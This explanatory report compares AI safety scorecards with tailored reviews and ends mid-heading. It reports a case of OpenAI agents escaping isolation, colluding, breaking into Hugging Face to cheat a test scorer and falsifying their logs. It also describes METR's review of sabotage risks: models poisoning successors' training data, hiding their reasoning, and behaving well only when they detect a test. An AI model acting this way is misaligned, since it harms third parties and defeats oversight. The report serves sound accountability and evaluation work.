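# Comparing AI developers on safety: standardised scorecards and tailored assessments

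## What is an AI safety rating, and what makes two ratings comparable?

An AI safety rating is an outside body's published judgement of how well a company manages the risks of the AI it builds. Most ratings cover frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The cutoff is a matter of convention, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes a widely reported rating called the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its July 2026 edition covered nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China, and Mistral from France. Anthropic came first with a C+,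 while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Outsiders have some reason to want independent assessments of AI safety. Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that frontier developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

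Raters rely heavily on two kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework set one threshold at the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with, say, an undergraduate science degree. A model that crossed it would need stronger safeguards and tighter security. The first such policy appeared in September 2023, and at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve, which differ a good deal. Only eight, for example, set out conditions for halting the development of a model. California's law SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish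 and follow a framework. A system card (some companies say "model card") is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting that model's test results and safeguards.

Ratings of AI companies are recent. Around the UK government's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published scores of six companies' policies by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. AI Lab Watch, a one-person website, followed in 2024. The French nonprofit SaferAI released its first ratings on 2 October 2024, as Chow (2024) reported in TIME. The Future of Life Institute's index first appeared in December 2024, although the institute's list of past editions dates it to November. Further editions came out in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. At the start of December 2026, the institute's home page still listed the July 2026 edition among its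 recent projects.

### Ratings, model tests, audits and certificates

People use the word "rating" loosely, and it helps to keep four things apart.

| | What the assessor examines | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | One model, run in one harness | The model's outputs | A number |
| Safety rating | A company's management of risk | Public documents, test results, survey answers | A grade, score or rank |
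| Audit | A company's claims and practices, against a stated standard | Non-public records and systems, staff interviews | A report with findings |
| Certificate | Whether a company or product meets a standard | Usually an audit | Pass or fail |

The harness is the software, tools and settings through which a tester runs the model. A good recent example of a model test is Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a "Safety Index" on 1 December 2026. The index scores models rather than companies. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight.

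Model tests also don't add up to a safety rating for a company. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, runs a tracker of 17 such benchmarks. iAfrica reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. Attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time. Another of the company's models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a rate of 62.8% on reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. These results don't determine what grade Google DeepMind should get, and the tests leave out much that matters. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, and that risk also depends on information security and on who makes the safety decisions.

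Audits can cover those things because auditors see non-public information, but most ratings can't. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* accurately describes the institute's grades as averaged expert assessments, not the results of an audit.

### Standardised and tailored

A standardised scorecard rates every developer on the same criteria and scale. It consists of indicators, the single items that a rater checks or grades, such as whether outside testers see a model before release. Each indicator or group of indicators has a weight, which is its share of the total score. The institute's index has 37 indicators. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is more detailed, scoring twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria each, for a total of 780 scores.

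In a tailored assessment, the assessor chooses the questions, evidence and methods for one developer or one model. Many audits are of this kind.

Two invented companies illustrate the difference. Kestrel keeps its model on its own servers and sells access to it. Linnet releases an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters (the "weights"). A rater asks both companies how they stop misuse after release.

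Kestrel can report that it scans requests, bans abusive accounts, updates its filters when someone finds a way round them, and can withdraw the model. Linnet can do almost none of this. It can't see what people do with their copies or recall them, and a competent user can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Linnet can try to enforce its licence, but most of its useful work comes before release, when it can keep hazardous material out of the training data, test a copy that its own staff have retrained to misbehave, or decide not to publish the model at all.

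On a standardised scorecard with indicators for monitoring, account bans and withdrawal, Kestrel gets full marks and Linnet gets zero. A tailored assessor would ask Linnet how much damage a copy of its model could do with the safeguards removed, and would ask Kestrel how often attackers get past its filters. These questions suit each company better, but the answers come in different units, so a reader can't put them on one scale to see which company is safer.

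Linnet's zero is at least partly accurate, because Linnet cannot stop misuse after release. In 2023 guidance quoted by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, the UK government said that many methods for preventing misuse are unavailable to a developer that releases a model openly. Meta, then the prominent open developer among the six, scored 48% in their review and lost most of its points on misuse and on securing model weights. By contrast, when asked about its last place in the index, Mistral told AFP in July 2026 that the index's framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

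Few real assessments are fully standardised or fully tailored. The institute's seven panel members all grade on the same indicators, but each member decides how much each indicator counts, and the report includes separate recommendations for each company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standardised process but choose their own methods.

### Three kinds of comparability

Two scores are comparable if the difference between them reflects a difference in what the rater assessed, not in how the rater assessed it. This condition can hold or fail in three separate places.

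Two companies' ratings are comparable only if they rest on identical questions and equally good evidence. The institute sent a survey to all nine companies, and the five that replied (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are also the top five in the ranking. Companies that take safety seriously may be the ones that answer surveys, or answering may let a company fill gaps that would otherwise count against it. Engagement with the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. The overall scores can't separate these explanations, so the gap between Z.ai in fifth place (0.88 on a scale that runs to 4.3) and Alibaba Cloud in sixth (0.87) deserves no weight.

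**Between editions of one rating.** A reader who wants to know whether companies are improving needs this year's scale to match last year's. The Future of Life Institute says it holds its indicators "largely stable", and its 2026 edition kept 35 from the previous one and added two, on major safety incidents and on military use. Even a small change in score can change a company's grade. OpenAI fell from 2.31 in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.28 seven months later, which took it from a C+ to a C. Of the eight companies in both editions, seven scored lower in 2026 and only Meta scored higher. Some of that decline is probably real, since the institute documents several companies weakening their pledges to pause, but some may come from the two new indicators, on which companies could easily do badly. The panel has changed too, with only four of the seven panellists from the *AI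 Safety Index* (2024) on the 2026 panel.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave Anthropic 82% in 2023, a B on their scale. Stelling and colleagues gave it 34% in 2025, which would have been an F on that same scale. The institute's panel gave it a C+ in 2026. All three ranked Anthropic first, but their ratings can't be converted into one another because they looked at different years and used different yardsticks. The first used the UK government's list of 42 practices, the second used standards drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the third used the panel's own view of adequate performance. Even with a shared yardstick, two raters could disagree, because grading takes judgement. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes marking frameworks from A to F, warns that the number of judgement calls could limit who can credibly do the marking.

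### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it claims to measure, and it comes apart from comparability in both directions.

If a rater scored companies by the page count of their safety frameworks, anyone could repeat the count and every difference would be real, but the score would be worthless as a measure of safety. Real indicators can have the same problem. In the 2023 review, all six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", and the reviewers suspected that the wording was too broad or vague to mean much. A company can also lose points by misunderstanding a question. Anthropic lost most of its points in that review on controls over training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about data from users, so its low mark there partly reflected how it had read the question.

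Whether a score is valid depends on what readers take it to measure. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect actual practice, and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Anthropic's 34% may be quite a good measure of what the company promises on paper, but it is thin evidence of how safely the company behaves. The institute goes further and calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", after comparing what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public with what their companies do.

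Conversely, an assessment can be accurate about one company but impossible to compare with any other. A team that spends two months inside a developer, reading its incident logs and trying to steal its model, might learn more about its security than any checklist could capture, since companies have good reason to keep many of their defences secret. But another developer would admit a different team on different terms. As Brundage and colleagues describe, developers that allow this access usually do so under bespoke contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, so even two sound reports may not provide a basis for ranking the companies.

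### Who uses ratings, and for what

How much comparability matters depends on the reader. Some want a ranking, some a pass mark, and some a diagnosis.

Journalists mostly want the ranking. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gave the order near the top, along with who had risen and fallen. Rankings can be misreported, as when the AFP story that NDTV carried put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, the reverse of their places in the institute's table. Staff and job applicants can also use a ranking, since someone with two offers has to choose between them. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring. Investors compare companies too, but they want to know how much risk they are exposed to, and the best of nine poor performers may still carry a lot of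 risk.

For customers, a pass mark is usually more useful than a ranking. A hospital that buys an AI system needs to know whether the supplier is good enough, which it can't learn from a rating of "first, with a C+". It also needs information about the particular model, which a company rating can't provide. This information matters even more to a customer that hosts an open-weight model itself. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, says such a customer wants to know that the model "has reasonable alignment built in" by default, because no developer is filtering requests.

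Legislators and regulators also need a pass mark, because they have to say what counts as a breach. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. In Europe, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must supply frameworks that meet specified criteria. A ranking is little help with either, because a company's position relative to others doesn't show whether it complies. Ratings can still show legislators where every company is weak and a new rule might be worth having.

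The companies themselves have most use for a diagnosis. SaferAI attached a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement to each of its 780 scores. The institute told OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and Meta to strengthen its protections for whistleblowers. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no safety frameworks to criticise, and the institute gave them the same three recommendations in the same words, the first of which was to publish one.

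## How does a standardised scorecard arrive at a grade?

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index is a good worked example because most of its 120 or so pages reproduce the evidence that the graders saw. The institute chose indicators and companies, collected evidence, and gave it to a panel of experts. It then averaged their letter grades within each domain and then across domains.

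### The evidence

The 37 indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): whether the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and lets outsiders test them or check its work.
- Current Harms (9): results on four sets of safety benchmarks, plus watermarking, user privacy, protection against retraining, military use and the company's record on serious incidents.
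- Safety Frameworks (4): how well the company's written policy identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk.
- Existential Safety (4): the company's strategy and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10): what the company publishes about how its models should behave, which voluntary codes it has signed, how it reports incidents and how it lobbies.

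The institute picked companies partly from the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models, as it stood on 11 April 2026. It also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier systems, and it required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

Staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026. Most of it came from public sources such as system cards, research papers, policies, testimony and news reports. A survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies, filled some gaps for the five companies that answered. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also leaves out some important practices, such as spending on cybersecurity to protect model weights, because companies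 rarely disclose them.

Some of the material came from other raters. SaferAI provided the indicators for Safety Frameworks and shared its own evidence, and AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research was used for Existential Safety. The institute's panel did all the grading, but an error in shared evidence can affect the results of every rater that uses it.

Staff then arranged everything into grading sheets, with a column for each company. On biological and chemical risk, Anthropic's column describes tests of Claude Opus 4.7, including attempts by nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to get dangerous help from it. OpenAI's column lists nine kinds of evaluation for GPT-5.5. The columns for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not Mentioned".

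A company rating based on a flagship model can leave out a more dangerous model that the company has restricted. The report's introduction focuses on Anthropic's Mythos system, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. But the sheet on dangerous capabilities covers Opus 4.7, which did worse than Mythos on several of the listed tests.

The sheets also summarise relevant Chinese rules, the EU's Code of Practice and American state laws. The institute offers these summaries as context and tells reviewers to use their own judgement, so complying with a law doesn't guarantee any particular grade.

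### From letters to a score

Each of the seven panellists graded only the domains that matched their expertise. In each of those domains, they gave every company one letter grade and could add a justification and recommendations. The scale was absolute, so a company's grade shouldn't depend on how the others did, and all nine companies could in principle get an A.

Panellists set their own weights within a domain, so one might focus mostly on outside testing and another on how hard the company tried to bring out a model's full capabilities. The institute averaged the panellists' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

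This procedure weights indicators differently, even though nobody set a weight for each one. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten, so an indicator carries on average about 4.2% of the score in Existential Safety and about 1.7% in Information Sharing.

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the panellists disagreed. Even a small disagreement can change a company's overall grade. If one of three panellists grading a domain marked a company a full letter lower, its overall score would fall by about 0.06, twice the drop that took OpenAI from a C+ to a C between the last two editions.

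### The 2026 results

The table gives the published grades. The last column is the average of each company's six domain letters, converted back into numbers.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Average of letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 |
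| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 |
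| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 |

Existential Safety is the weakest domain. Six companies failed it. The three that passed earned their marks mostly for research and for supporting outside researchers, and the panel found no explicit safety strategy even at those three.

### Working one grade by hand

The index uses the American grade-point scale, extended to 4.3 for an A+. An A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7, a B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and zero for an F. Anthropic's six letters, in the order of the table, therefore give:

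(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66, probably because the institute averages the unrounded domain scores and rounds down when it prints the letters. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives OpenAI's Risk Assessment score as 2.54. That is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but the table shows a C+. The institute also describes the numbers as "grade boundaries", which suggests a company must reach 2.7 to get a B-.

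The other companies' scores also fit this explanation. All nine published scores are higher than the average of the company's letters, whereas rounding to the nearest letter would tend to put some scores above the average and some below. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) shows the same pattern for all eight companies it graded. With Anthropic's 2026 letters, rounding down could account for a gap of up to 0.35, so a gap of 0.11 is unremarkable.

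The institute seems to round the overall grades down too. Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.04 short of a B-. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-, and only Mistral would fail. Press coverage of the index led with the finding that no company scored above a C+, which would not hold under that rounding rule.

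Rounding down is reasonable, since many schools award a grade only when a score reaches its threshold. But the institute doesn't seem to have rounded down consistently. Its results table gives OpenAI's 2.28 a C, which Axios also reported, while its written summary gives the same score a C+.

The letters also lose information at the bottom of the scale, where an F covers everything from zero to just under 0.7. Mistral's five Fs can't all be zeros, because its overall score would then be below 0.17, which is lower than its published score. The published scores put Z.ai 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, even though the two have the same letter grades in five domains and Alibaba Cloud has the better grade in Governance.

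An overall score can also hide changes in the domain grades. Anthropic's overall score was 2.67 in December 2025 and 2.66 in July 2026, but all six of its domain grades changed. Risk Assessment fell from a B to a C+ and Information Sharing from an A- to a B+, while the other four rose by one step each.

One of those rises is odd, because Anthropic went from a C+ to a B- in Safety Frameworks in the same edition in which a reviewer complained that its retreat on its framework had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still judged the framework the most detailed of the five that the rated companies had published, and other reviewers may have given that more weight. The underlying score may also have risen only slightly and crossed a grade boundary. Readers can't tell from the published grades whether either explanation is right.

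### Scoring against a checklist

SaferAI leaves much less to the individual grader. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into 65 criteria, each with its own checklist. One criterion is that the framework sets out a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk the company will accept, for every kind of risk it covers. A company could express this tolerance as a number of deaths, an amount of economic damage or a described scenario.

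Graders give each criterion one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the practice, 50% means it covers the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. A firm promise, such as "we will", earns more than a vague one, such as "we may consider". On some criteria, a company can get full marks in either of two ways, such as running strong evaluations itself or paying outsiders to do so.

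One researcher marked three of the four groups of criteria, and another marked the fourth, on risk governance. Two more researchers then checked that the marks were consistent across companies. The criteria have fixed weights within each group, and each group counts for a quarter of the total. For example, Anthropic's group scores were 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which average to its published total of 34%.

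The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, although Anthropic got 75%. SaferAI calls its standard aspirational, so low scores were to be expected.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best mark any of the twelve had earned on each criterion. This partly answers the objection that the criteria are impossible to meet, since at least one company has already written each of the commitments behind that score into a framework. The gap was widest in risk governance, where the best marks combined would give 75% and the median company got 20%.

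I would expect the 54% to be a little too high, though.

Picking the highest of twelve marks on each criterion also selects for generous grading. And a company might struggle to adopt everyone's best practices at once, even if each is feasible alone.

SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. G42 may have ranked third because its framework is good, but it also had help from people who knew what SaferAI looks for. The marks also go out of date quickly. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026.

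Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is simpler still. It consists of yes-or-no indicators about what a company discloses, and each yes adds to a score out of 100. For training data, a grader checks only whether the company discloses the information specified in the indicator, not whether its account is good. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each.

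Some of that fall may reflect changes to the index rather than companies becoming more secretive. The 2025 edition added indicators on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and it covered xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. A newcomer with 14 points lowers the average even if every other company discloses as much as before. Yes-or-no scoring makes it easier for two graders to agree, but the indicators can still change from year to year.

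AI Lab Watch, the website that Zach Stein-Perlman ran alone and last updated in September 2025, also gave percentages, but for a much wider range of safety practices. Such percentages are hard to interpret. AI Lab Watch and SaferAI both gave Google DeepMind 20%, but the two figures are barely comparable, because SaferAI marked one policy document and Stein-Perlman marked the company's conduct more broadly. Neither figure means that Google DeepMind is a fifth of the way to being safe or has removed a fifth of the risk. A score on the Transparency Index is easier to interpret, because it reflects how many of the listed disclosures a company makes.

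### An early design for expert grading

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a different approach in 2024, when only four companies had published safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* has seven criteria, 21 indicators and six grades from A to F. The criteria cover whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check.

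The credibility criterion, for example, leaves a lot to the grader's judgement. Its three indicators are whether there is a clear causal explanation of how the framework would keep risk down, whether evidence supports that explanation, and whether relevant experts find it believable. Assessing these takes much more knowledge than checking whether a framework mentions a risk tolerance.

It also allows a harsher verdict. The three authors point out that the ideal framework might forbid training frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. A grader who believed this could fail a framework that followed every current best practice. SaferAI's 54% could not reveal such a problem, because it combines only what companies already do.

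The authors suggested three ways to apply the rubric. Outside researchers could fill in a survey, an auditor could grade the company with access to confidential information, or experts could take part in a Delphi study, in which they grade separately, discuss their reasons in a workshop and revise their grades. The Future of Life Institute's procedure is closest to the survey. A Delphi round would help separate real disagreements from cases where one panellist had missed something in the sheets, though it might also lead panellists to defer to the most confident among them.

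The rubric gives its seven criteria equal weight. The paper that proposes it lists this as a limitation because the criteria are unlikely to be equally important. The paper also raises the concern that graders will struggle to tell six grades apart, and the institute's scale has thirteen.

### What each method gains and loses

The main advantage of a checklist is that other people can check the result. SaferAI gave its evidence for every mark, so a company that thinks it deserved 50% instead of 25% can challenge the evidence for that mark. A second team might still give different marks. SaferAI's researchers discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, and they accept that reasonable people could draw the line between 25% and 50% differently.

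The drawback is that a company can score well without being careful. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that defines clear capability thresholds but sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It would still score well on having thresholds. A company could likewise promise an outside audit and then hire an auditor with little expertise or independence. Some companies also break their promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

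Experts can take into account events that a checklist doesn't cover. Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable to the institute's panel, but the panel marked the company down for suppressing dissent because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which stops people from criticising the company. Reviewers also gave Alibaba Cloud credit for properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. A checklist could include items for both, but only if its designers had thought of them beforehand.

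However, experts don't always treat similar evidence the same way. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published very little about whistleblowing. Some of the institute's reviewers concluded that there was not much to evaluate, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported any retaliation. A company's grade could therefore depend on which reviewers it got.

Military use, one of the two new indicators, raises a similar problem. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had reversed earlier bans on military work, and that xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence partnerships. But its reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic, which they criticised for "questionable military engagements". They may have had good reason, since Anthropic's model was reportedly linked to a strike on a school. Still, with a checklist they would have had to mark all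 nine companies on military use.

The institute recognises a tension between giving experts discretion and keeping their grades consistent. It could show readers how serious the problem is, without naming the panellists, by publishing the highest and lowest grade each company received in each domain. If every panellist had given Anthropic between a C and a B- for Risk Assessment, the C+ would mean much more than if the grades had ranged from a D to an A.

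## How does an assessment tailored to one developer work?

A tailored assessment starts from something specific to one developer, such as an argument it has made, a promise in its own policy or an incident. Panels and checklists instead use questions chosen before anyone looks at a particular company. Tailored assessments take four main forms, which often overlap.

In a risk report review, the developer first writes its own account of the dangers its models pose. Outside reviewers read it, usually along with material the public doesn't see, and ask for whatever is missing. They then publish where they agree and disagree with the developer.

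A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer states a main claim, splits it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and attaches evidence to each. Linnet, the invented company that releases open-weight models, might claim that nobody could get serious help with a biological weapon from its new model. It could argue that the training data contained no hazardous material, and that its staff had tried and failed to restore the missing knowledge by retraining a copy. A reviewer might accept the evidence about the data but doubt the retraining test, because outsiders may have more money or patience than Linnet's staff.

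In an audit against the company's own policy, the auditor checks whether the company did what it said it would. For each commitment, the auditor works out what records would exist if the company had honoured it, and looks for them. If Kestrel promises to test every model for hacking ability before release, the auditor can ask for the results and compare their dates with the release dates.

After an incident, investigators collect logs and interview staff to try to establish what happened and why.

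### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a detailed review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). In that report, Anthropic assessed the risk that its own deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The company concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

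The report works much like a safety case. It covers nine ways in which sabotage could lead to disaster, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or skewing decisions inside a major government. It also makes three general claims about Claude Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
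- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay stable from one interaction to the next.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the formal review began on 20 August, when Anthropic shared a draft. METR also saw the unredacted text, a critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not reached a threshold in its safety framework.

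METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked it to confirm or explain each one. One concerned whether Anthropic had penalised the model in training for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model penalised for writing down bad intentions may simply learn to stop writing them down.

Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A rater working from public documents would have had little chance of prompting that correction.

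METR's access was also limited. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. It wanted to test the accuracy of the company's checklist answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account didn't differ substantially from Anthropic's.

The reviewers sorted their objections by severity. A "minor" issue was very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a "significant" one created real doubt about a supporting claim, and a "critical" one was likely to affect the main conclusion. In an earlier version of the review, they raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic's revisions, the final version had 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical issues.

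Two of the significant issues were related. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR pointed out that some harmful reasoning might be simple enough for the model to do without writing anything down. Recognising a safety test might also be simple enough. If Opus 4 behaved well because it could tell it was being tested, Anthropic's tests would be weaker evidence that it had no dangerous goals. The remaining significant issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged how hard it would be to sabotage its safety research or poison its training data. That difficulty depends heavily on the company's own precautions.

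METR assessed 16 claims. It agreed with 14 and "mostly" agreed with the other two, which were about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Overall, it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

This agreement rested partly on Opus 4's weak capabilities, which, along with METR's experience with earlier models, made METR less worried about its own objections. The same gaps in the evidence would therefore matter more for a stronger successor. METR advised Anthropic to develop tests that could establish an upper bound on the abilities of models that do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

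### Later reviews and the company's own thresholds

METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports. METR (2026) reviewed a February draft of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, then a March draft that incorporated changes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating AI research. It published both its original review and an updated one, which anticipated changes to the public version of the report.

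The most intensive review so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

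Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. Inside access let METR include models that Anthropic hadn't released, which raised the estimate to 1.9 on the company's benchmark index. METR also saw informal polls in which staff put their own speed-up at as much as 12 times, but treated them as very weak evidence.

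On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A company can therefore be right that the risk is low but wrong about whether its models have crossed a threshold in its policy, so an audit against the policy has to assess the two separately.

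Readers can't check much of this work. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. That is a reasonable defence, and METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

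### Investigating an incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while they were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skills. An agent is an AI system that acts on its own, for example by running code. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the agents' behaviour.

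METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the access its investigators had at OpenAI. They spent six days there over three visits. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back to work with more data after they pointed out gaps. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

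The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though agents recognised that it was outside their assigned task. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Agents had also experimented with falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

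A checklist shared across companies would not have turned up these findings. An index can cover how a company reports serious incidents, but someone writing indicators for nine companies in early 2026 would have had little reason to ask whether agents had organised a joint project or forged their own logs. The investigators explain a sequence of events and the apparent motives behind it. Unlike a grade, their conclusions do not show how well OpenAI manages risk overall.

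They leave that open partly because of the agreed scope. The team could answer seven questions about a period that OpenAI had defined. OpenAI had asked for one of them, on whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, the quality of its investigation, a later breach of its systems, and how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reported that METR had published a proposal for such investigations one day before the agreement, and that the proposal made the training question central.

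Many transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and METR expects that other errors remain.

### The audit that Brundage and colleagues propose

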